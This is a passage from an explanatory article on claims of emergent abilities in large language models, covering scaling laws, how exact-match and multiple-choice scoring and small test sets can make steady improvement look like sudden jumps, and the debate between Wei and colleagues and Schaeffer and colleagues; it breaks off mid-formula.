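# How test design and definitions of suddenness shape claims of emergent AI capabilities

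## What is claimed when a capability is called emergent

An AI capability is called emergent when small versions of a system lack it, larger versions have it, and observers describe its appearance as sudden, unpredictable or both. Researchers began to use the term in this sense around 2021, mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The claim drew attention outside the field because a harmful ability might appear in the same way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of models that become able, at a certain size, to find and exploit critical software flaws. Defenders would cope less well with this ability if they had not expected it.

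### Loss, scale and test scores

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the token that really comes next in the training text gets a higher one. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of T tokens,

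L = −(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that stood at position t. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so lower loss means better prediction.

Scale is the size of the training effort, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The survey *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergent" its usual meaning. It lists OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six operations per parameter per token.

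Loss changes predictably with scale, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that relation. The simplest has the form L = a · C⁻ᵇ, where L is loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. It is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Developers can therefore fit the line to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Loss cannot keep falling forever, because text is partly unpredictable for any model, but Wei and colleagues cite curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

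People usually want a low loss because they want a more capable model. To measure what a model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark's chance level is the score that random guessing would get. It is 25% with four options per question, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model has to write out a number.

### Smooth loss and abrupt tasks

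Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed to a mismatch between loss and benchmark scores. As models scale up, loss on a broad body of text falls regularly enough for developers to budget by it, while performance on one task may stay flat across several orders of magnitude and then climb steeply. Ganguli and colleagues saw no contradiction, because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss barely changes. Similarly, the weather on one day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

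Their clearest case is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models of the same design but different sizes on 2,000 random problems such as "What is 556 plus 497?" and counted only exact answers as correct. Models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Memorization does not explain the result, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a digit, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

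Ganguli and colleagues also cite the performance of DeepMind's Gopher model on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The second-largest version had 7.1 billion, so the jump covers a fortyfold increase in size with no measurement in between.

Models needed more scale to beat chance on the Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one worked example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design or its training on next-token prediction was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's later PaLM, which kept the ordinary design, scored clearly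 above chance in its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The explanation from Brown and colleagues was plausible, but beating chance did not require the change they proposed.

Newer models have long superseded the systems that produced these results. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave three-digit sums to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which got between 98.5% and 100% right. These sums were easier than those of 2020 because they involved no carrying, but the scores are still far above the 8% that the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got then. Thresholds had already begun to move when Wei and colleagues were writing. They counted 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance although GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, did not, probably because of better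 data and changes in design. A sentence such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore describes one family of models and how its developers trained it, and the threshold can differ in other models.

### The definition of 2022 and where it came from

Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They described performance as staying near chance up to some critical scale and then rising well above chance, and called this pattern a "phase transition", a term from physics.

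They traced the idea to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that nobody can understand large aggregates of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). He was writing about how wholes relate to their parts. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) gives the example that a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. McKenzie treats novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, as the defining mark of emergence, and notes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it. Claims about language models instead compare small models with large ones, and a small model is a separate system trained with fewer resources, not a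 part of the large one.

In the blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, at whatever speed, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. His example of a sharp change was uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only above a certain mass, and specialization was a more continuous one. In their survey, Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from this post but reserved "emergent" for abilities with the sharp curve, so the word was now used in both senses. CSET points out that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the survey's claims depend on both. Berti and colleagues still find no consensus on what the term means. Some writers would define it by what happens inside the model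 rather than by test scores, including Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

Wei and colleagues applied this definition to published results. Their table of emergent abilities ranges from 8-digit addition, where writing out intermediate steps helped models with 40 million or more parameters, to Word in Context, which emerged at 540 billion. They also sorted by hand all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a benchmark collection built by many researchers, according to whether performance improved smoothly, emerged, or stayed at chance for every model. About 40 tasks fitted none of these groups, often because they had too few questions to give a stable score. Arithmetic, the source of the most famous example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and they put several simple arithmetic tasks in the smooth group.

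Wei, the survey's first author, later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It includes 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and twelve prompting or training methods that help only large models. The total indicates little about how common emergence is, partly because the list counts each MMLU subject separately. The survey's table had only three rows for MMLU, one for the average over all 57 subjects and two for groups of 26 and 30 subjects. Of the 51 MMLU entries, 44 first appear with the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and the next-smaller version had 7 billion parameters. The list documents many differences between small and large models, but for most entries it cannot show whether performance would have jumped or risen steadily at the sizes in between, which nobody trained.

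### Three claims in one word

Calling an ability "emergent" can mean that it was absent and is now present, that it appeared suddenly, or that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Wei and colleagues infer from an ability's absence in small models that it could not have been predicted, but this does not follow. CSET compares professional basketball players with themselves at age five. They lacked the skill then and have it now, but they gained it through years of small improvements. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* separates the claim that performance rises sharply at some point from the claim that we do not know in advance where that point is.

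A capability can appear abruptly and still be predictable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer builds four models that can take in 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens at a time, and a test whose questions all concern the last line of a 3,000-token document. The models read from the beginning and lose whatever does not fit. The first three score at chance and the fourth scores 95%. The jump is abrupt, but anyone who knew the four limits could have predicted which model would succeed.

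A forecast can fail even when scores rise gradually. For example, eight models, each twice the size of the one before, might score 30, 32, 34, 36, 40, 45, 51 and 58%. No step is larger than seven points, and few people would call any of them a jump. But a forecaster who drew a straight line through the first four scores would have predicted 44% for the last model, which is 14 points too low.

An ability can also surprise people because nobody looked for it. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to try it. This kind of surprise doesn't require a sudden jump, since the ability may have improved a little with each model without anyone measuring it.

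Suddenness and unpredictability also have different practical consequences. If a change is sudden but foreseeable, developers can prepare safeguards in advance. If it is gradual but unforeseen, they have time to react, provided somebody is measuring it. Only a change that is both sudden and unforeseen comes without warning, and this is the case in which the word "emergent" has caused alarm.

### From probabilities to a verdict

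A model produces probabilities over tokens. Researchers make six choices to get from those probabilities to the claim that a capability has emerged, and GPT-3's addition test illustrates what depends on each choice.

The scale at which an ability seems to emerge depends on the questions chosen to test it. Brown and colleagues tested the same models on sums with different numbers of digits. With two-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter model was already right about half the time, and the largest model was always right. With five-digit numbers, even the largest model got only about one sum in ten right. The survey's table therefore has two entries for addition and subtraction, one for three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and one for four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion.

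A scoring rule then turns the answer to question i into a number sᵢ. Here the rule was exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one wrong digit scored the same as nonsense. Wei and colleagues also examined loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved among small models whose ordinary scores stayed near chance. The later argument that many jumps come from the scoring builds on that observation.

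The benchmark result is usually the average over all n questions, S = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ, and an average can combine very different curves. On MMLU, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences between the second-largest and the largest models, and least in science and mathematics.

How sudden a rise in score looks depends partly on the horizontal axis. GPT-3's models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and between the two largest, accuracy on three-digit sums rises from 8% to 80%. On the usual logarithmic axis, that rise takes up a little over a third of the width and looks like a cliff. On a linear axis, the seven smaller models crowd into the first 7% of the width, and the same rise becomes a long slope across the rest.

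Whether the curve contains a jump depends on how a jump is defined. Wei and colleagues required performance to be "near-random" at smaller scales and "substantially above random" at larger ones, but set no figure for either. They acknowledged that this left room for judgement, and had two authors agree on every BIG-Bench task they labelled emergent. Their table lists three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got 8% of sums right. A reader who requires a model to get most sums right would put it at 175 billion.

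The last choice is what evidence a forecaster may use, and calling a capability "unpredictable" means little until that is specified. Wei and colleagues had in mind extrapolation from smaller models' scores on the same task. For Word in Context, those scores were flat at 50% and gave no hint of a rise. A forecaster who also had the loss on the correct answers, or the history of other tasks that had once looked equally hopeless, would have had more to go on.

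## How scoring rules and small test sets turn steady improvement into a jump

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. When the right answer is many tokens long, a model can improve bit by bit for a long time before its score rises. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, expressed this idea as a formula and tested it. They argued that the choice of scoring rule had produced many of the reported jumps, while the models improved steadily.

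### From falling loss to a cliff in exact match

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)⁻ᵇ

where b and c are positive constants. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. Therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)⁻ᵇ)

and p climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now let L stand for the length of the answer in tokens. To score 1 on exact match, the model must get all L tokens right. If every token has the same chance p, and an error on one token makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, then

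exact match ≈ pᴸ

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length,

edit distance ≈ L · (1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two formulas give these values:

| Chance of each right token (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
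|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

On five-token answers, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.25 to 0.5 removes a third of a model's token errors and adds three points to its exact-match score. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 removes slightly fewer errors in total but adds 42 points. The slope of pᴸ is L · pᴸ⁻¹, so one more percentage point of p adds 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.25 and 3.3 points when p is 0.9. Edit distance falls by 0.05 tokens in both cases. With longer answers, exact match rises steeply only at higher values of p. For a 20-token answer, it is only 12% at p = 0.9 but reaches 82% at 0.99.

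GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit the formula well. The formula sets the negative logarithm of the exact-match score equal to L · (N/c)⁻ᵇ, a power law in N. This logarithm is 2.53 for the version with 13 billion parameters, which got 8% of the sums right, and 0.22 for the version with 175 billion, which got 80%. A power law through these two points has b ≈ 0.93 and predicts a score of 0.9% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters, close to the 1% that Berti and colleagues give for the version of about that size. A single power law can therefore account for the rise from 1% to 8% to 80%, although three points make a weak test.

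But the exponent is very large. With b = 0.05, as in the earlier scaling-law example, the same increase in scale would have raised the score from 8% to only about 11%. The loss on these sums must have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text usually falls. The formula explains how a fast, smooth fall in loss produces a jump in the exact-match score, but not why the loss on sums fell so fast.

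### Where the formula is only approximate

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. They keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

The independence assumption isn't needed for a single question. If a model samples each token from its own probabilities, its chance of producing the whole right answer is exactly the product of each correct token's probability given the correct tokens before it. The formula pᴸ becomes an approximation when one average p is used for all tokens and all questions. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and every token wrong on the other half. Its average p is 0.5, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of about 3% on five-token answers, but the true score is 50%. When errors cluster like this, pᴸ is too low and the real curve is less steep than the formula predicts.

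Errors can also become more frequent as an answer goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving seven models a list of words, each paired with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on each turn, its chance of having made no errors would remain above one half for about 69 turns, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69. For the best of the seven, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, that chance fell below one half within 15 turns.

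Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value even when they had corrected every earlier total, and it fell further as they put in more wrong totals. The wrong totals did not lower the accuracy of models that reason at length before they answer. Measuring p on the first step and raising it to a power may therefore greatly overestimate a model's accuracy on long answers, although the formula is still a good guide to the shape of the curve.

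### One threshold per question

Many of the tasks listed as emergent abilities are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. Wei and colleagues inferred from this that the lack of partial credit could explain only part of the phenomenon. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that multiple-choice grading distorts the curve in a different way, because the score on a question changes all at once when the model comes to rate the right option as the most probable.

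Take a question with two options and four models of increasing size, which give the right option probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Multiple-choice grade scores them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score is a squared error, so lower is better. Its general form is

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)²

where n is the number of questions, qᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With two options, Schaeffer and colleagues count only the right one, which leaves (1 − q)². The four models then score 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, and nothing special happens between the second and the third.

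However, a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If one question flips from wrong to right at 2 billion parameters, another at 5 billion and a third at 40 billion, the average rises gradually even though each flip is sudden. The average jumps only if many questions flip within a narrow range of scale. The scoring rule makes such a shared shift look more abrupt than it is, but it cannot create the shift.

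A continuous score can also mislead, because the loss on the right answer can fall without the model getting better at choosing it. Of the six BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues saw loss improve before the ordinary score did, three are multiple-choice. On these three, the loss on the wrong options fell along with the loss on the right one while accuracy stayed near chance. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, so that fewer options received a probability close to zero. At those sizes, the models were becoming less overconfident but no better at telling right from wrong options. The losses on right and wrong options separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

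### Tests too small to register a low success rate

The number of questions also matters. Scores on a test with n questions can only be multiples of 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. A model with p = 0.25 on a five-token answer has a true exact-match rate of about 0.1%. On a test of 100 questions, it will get none right about 91% of the time, because (1 − 0.25⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91. With 1,000 questions, the chance of a zero is still 38%. With 10,000, the model should get about ten right, and a zero is very unlikely. If p then doubles to 0.5, the model gets about three questions in 100 right, so on the 100-question test the ability appears to begin at that point.

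Models seldom score zero on multiple-choice tests, but scores on small tests are noisy. If a model guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each, its score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. One run of the test cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned enough to have a true score of 29%. Some BIG-Bench tasks are even smaller. Logical arguments, one of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues report emergence, has 32 questions, so a single lucky guess raises the score by about three points. For this reason, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) excludes every BIG-Bench subtask with fewer than 100 questions.

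Small tests flatten the performance curve at small scale by making weak models look as if they had no ability at all. This matters because the usual definition of emergence requires near-chance performance at small scale. But small tests cannot produce the steep rise at larger scale. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 addition problems, enough to register a success rate of 0.1%, and performance still rose steeply. More questions, or many attempts at each question, would show more clearly what the smallest models could do.

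### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

For their first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query through OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed the models two worked examples, then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, accuracy followed the familiar curve, staying near zero for the smaller models and then rising steeply. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. As the formulas predict, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while edit distance rose roughly in proportion to it. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance.

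The first comparison is well designed because only the scoring changed, so the models' answers cannot explain the difference between the two curves. Berti and colleagues raise several objections to the rest. The edit-distance curves are irregular at some answer lengths, and Schaeffer and colleagues call the match between their formula and the data "qualitative" without giving error bounds or a statistical test. With only four models, the largest of them 26 times the size of the next, it is hard to tell an irregularity from noise, or a smooth curve from one with a break. These objections weaken the claim that the improvement was predictable, but not the claim that exact match exaggerates it.

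Berti and colleagues also question how edit distance assigns credit. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that writes 2724 has only one digit wrong and gets most of the credit, although it is off by 7,000. A model that adds each column separately and never carries would always write 9614, getting two of the four digits right without being able to add numbers that require carrying. A model's edit-distance score can therefore improve steadily while the model learns parts of the procedure that are useless on their own. This makes edit distance a failure as a measure of the ability to add, but it can still show whether a model's outputs were changing while its exact-match score stayed flat, and Schaeffer and colleagues need it only for that.

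The retest on more questions has a different weakness. Its results are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, as Berti and colleagues point out, whereas the earlier plot's axis was linear. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as tall as a rise from 10% to 100%, because both are tenfold. For the longer answers, exact match went from below 10% for the models with 1 to 10 billion parameters to nearly 100% for the largest, and on the logarithmic plot this looks like one more step in a steady climb. In the plot's caption, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics. That is wrong for the ordinary meaning of a jump, because the larger test gave the small models scores above zero but did not remove the big rise. The formula pᴸ predicts that rise, however, so the objection refutes the caption's claim but not the formula.

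### When the task itself is all or nothing

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts the whole calculation but denies that it matters. In Wei's example, someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei says partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add. Wei argues that researchers should measure what users care about, which for many tasks is exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this. They write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

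Long tasks support Wei's case better than an addition problem does. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. A model with 99% accuracy per step finishes the job 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy finishes it 90% of the time. By the measure Sinha and colleagues use, the length of job the model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. When a program crashes if one line is wrong, exact match is a requirement of the task rather than a researcher's scoring choice. Someone who pays for finished jobs of this kind will see a sudden change even though the accuracy on each step rose gradually.

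Wei's reply therefore rebuts anyone who concludes from the rescoring that the jumps are unimportant or that users would not notice them, but it does not show that anything abrupt happened in the model. The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about when a model becomes useful and the other about how it got there. Someone worried about dangerous abilities needs both answers. An attack that requires 50 correct steps in a row may go from hopeless to feasible within one generation of models, and evaluators could have anticipated this from the success rate on single steps.

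### What the count of emergent tasks shows

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so their second test used published results. They reasoned that a jump that belongs to a model and a task should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mostly under a few. BIG-Bench lists a preferred metric for each task, and they counted 39 such metrics. They calculated the breakthroughness of each curve, its total rise divided by the typical step between neighbouring models, and found high values under at most five metrics. They then checked the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei had labelled by hand. These fell under only four metrics, two of which, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

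The first count depends on the threshold. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues required a breakthroughness above 100. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the curve's breakthroughness is only 85 divided by 10, or 8.5.

The 92% figure means little until we know how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall. If they scored 92% of all tasks, we would expect about 92% of the emergent ones to fall under them even if the scoring had no effect. Ye and colleagues provide a partial answer. For their own study of BIG-Bench records, they kept only results whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's text and a reference text. This left 93% of the records they had at that point. They had already removed the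 tasks that run as computer programs, so the share for the whole benchmark may differ.

Ye and colleagues do not report each of the three metrics' share of the records. If ROUGE-L makes up 5% of the records, the other two make up 88%, and their 92% share of the emergent cases is about what chance would give. If ROUGE-L makes up 40%, the other two make up 53%, and 92% would be a real concentration. Either way, the remaining 36 metrics share 7% of the records, so there were few chances to observe a jump on most of them. Some also measure things such as gender bias, for which nobody would expect a rise from chance to competence. The count would therefore look much the same whether or not the scoring explanation were true.

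Schaeffer and colleagues also rightly warn that, among the many curves a large benchmark produces, a few will look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which multiply to some 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million). The warning applies to anyone who searches a large benchmark for striking plots. It applies less to three-digit addition, where the rise is far too large to be luck.

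A better test changes the metric but keeps the same task and model. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This demonstration covers only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues object that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not show a jump under the original metric either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues still found a jump on MMLU when they used the Brier score. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that separate training runs can split into successes and failures even under a continuous score.

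### Jumps made to order in vision networks

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make sudden abilities appear in image-processing networks by changing only the scoring. Nobody had reported such abilities in these networks, which was one reason the jumps in language models seemed special.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the networks by the share of images reconstructed with an error below a cut-off c, for certain values of c the score stayed flat and then rose sharply. In a second experiment, networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to get several in a row right to score at all. A third experiment did the same with handwritten digits,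 in sets of up to ten. If a network classifies each image correctly with probability p, it gets L independent images right with probability pᴸ. A network that is right 80% of the time therefore gets ten in a row right in 11% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 90%.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump in several kinds of network. They do not show how many of the published jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues picked cut-offs and test set sizes that produced the curve they wanted, whereas BIG-Bench's creators had mostly chosen their metrics before anyone looked for emergence.

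### Tasks on which the loss itself bends

The derivation assumes that the loss on the task falls smoothly. Where it doesn't, the scoring rule cannot be the full explanation. Wei and colleagues plotted the loss for three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must write out its answer: altered arithmetic problems, unscrambling words, and transliteration involving the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). In all three they saw an "elbow", where the loss began to fall faster, at the scale where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei later singled out the IPA task because its loss has a large kink that breaks the trend of the smaller models.

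Wei and colleagues also scored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench offers, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit and still have a threshold. Two of the metrics, ROUGE and BLEU, compare short runs of words in the model's text with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both and found that a small change in the error rate per token can change the scores sharply. BLEU usually counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero. A threshold could also explain the jump in BLEU scores for French–English translation, which Berti and colleagues cite as emergence under a continuous metric. The kink in the IPA loss is harder to dismiss, since loss has no threshold.

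Schaeffer and colleagues allow for such cases. They discuss a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that some curves follow one power law up to a break and a different one after it, which would make the change real. They also mention Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn language in discrete pieces, and that a task becomes possible once a model has learned all the pieces it requires. Both explanations could hold for some tasks, while scoring explains the jumps on others.

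### How far the mirage claim reaches

The claim has strong and weak versions. In their limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues make a weak one, writing that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones. None of the objections defeats this version. The derivation, the rescored arithmetic and the vision experiments support it, even if the BIG-Bench count turns out to be meaningless.

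Public accounts went further. Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The IPA task and the tests on which the Brier score still jumps are counterexamples. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that jumps remain in the literature under continuous metrics and when the model has to predict only one step. The broad claim still circulates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents the suddenness of emergence as contested, but describes loss and token probabilities as following a smooth, predictable power law, without noting the exceptions.

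The experiments do not support the Stanford article's conclusion that people need not worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident, or Schaeffer's view, quoted there, that "we should be able to see it coming". Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models, and a curve that looks smooth once all its points are known can still be hard to extend. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the researchers had not explained how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Wei similarly thought that surrogate scores such as loss would be very valuable if they could forecast exact-match scores in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

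The formula shows why such a forecast is difficult. Suppose a developer predicts from small models that the next one will have p = 0.8 on each token of a five-token answer, and p turns out to be 0.9. Because of that 0.1 error, the developer forecasts an exact-match score of 33%, but the model scores 59%. With a 20-token answer, the forecast would be 1% and the actual score 12%.

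## How answer format, mixed difficulty and prompting change the curve

When a model writes out its answer, its exact-match score depends only on the probabilities it gives to the right tokens. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. A forecaster could therefore perfectly predict the probability the next model will give to every right answer and still get its multiple-choice score wrong.

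### Why the wrong options matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. It begins with the log-probability of the right option, ln p, which is the loss on that option with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives p itself, the option's probability among everything the model could have written. The next step ignores everything except the listed options:

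share of the right option = p(right) / Σⱼ p(option j)

Accuracy is then 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three models of increasing size must complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", with four cities as options. These invented probabilities show what can happen:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.300 |
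| Sydney | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Melbourne | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Perth | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on Canberra | 4.61 | 3.22 | 1.20 |
| Canberra's share of the four | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The medium model assigns Canberra four times the probability that the small model did, so its loss on the right answer is lower. But it assigns Sydney more than twelve times the probability, so the score drops from 1 to 0. The Brier score also gets worse, because it is calculated from each option's share of the probability. Switching to a continuous score therefore does not solve this problem.

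Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how often this happens, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To get more levels of compute, they included many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For each question and model family, they calculated the rank correlation between compute and the result of each step. A correlation of 1 means more compute always gave a higher value.

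On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of them had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log-probability of the right answer. Converting it to a probability made no difference, because the models stay in the same order. Comparing the right answer only with the other listed options cut the proportion to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score kept it at roughly that level, and switching to accuracy reduced it further. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues report similar patterns on the other benchmarks.

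The last drop comes partly from calculating a rank correlation on answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a family's models get a question wrong up to some level of compute and right above it. If a fraction q of the models get it right, the rank correlation is about √(3q(1 − q)), which exceeds 0.75 only when q is between a quarter and three quarters. A question can therefore fail the test even when the models change from wrong to right only once. This objection does not apply to the drop from 90% to 40%, because the shares are continuous.

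These figures describe single questions, and a benchmark average can follow compute more closely because independent ups and downs partly cancel. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the effect of the wrong options does not simply average out, and a small example supports them. In it, a model gives the right option a share of 0.4 on each of two questions. On the first question, the three wrong options get 0.2 each, so the model answers correctly. On the second, they get 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, so it answers wrongly. The wrong options average 0.2 on both questions, so a forecaster who knew only the averages would expect a score of 100% instead of 50%.

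Forecasting accuracy would therefore require predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities usually rise along with that of the right option, which gives some hope of predicting them. However, for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Learning to answer with a letter

In the Australian example, researchers compare the options as pieces of text. *OLMES* (Gu et al., 2024), a standard for testing language models, calls this the cloze format. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options with labels such as A, B, C and D, and researchers compare the probabilities of the labels. People take such tests this way, but the task is unnatural for a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Until the model can connect an answer with its label, its score does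 not reflect its knowledge of the subject.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions on a four-option test, can connect an answer with its letter on a fraction f of them, and guesses whenever it lacks either. If the two are independent, its expected score is

score = 1/4 + (3/4) · f · k

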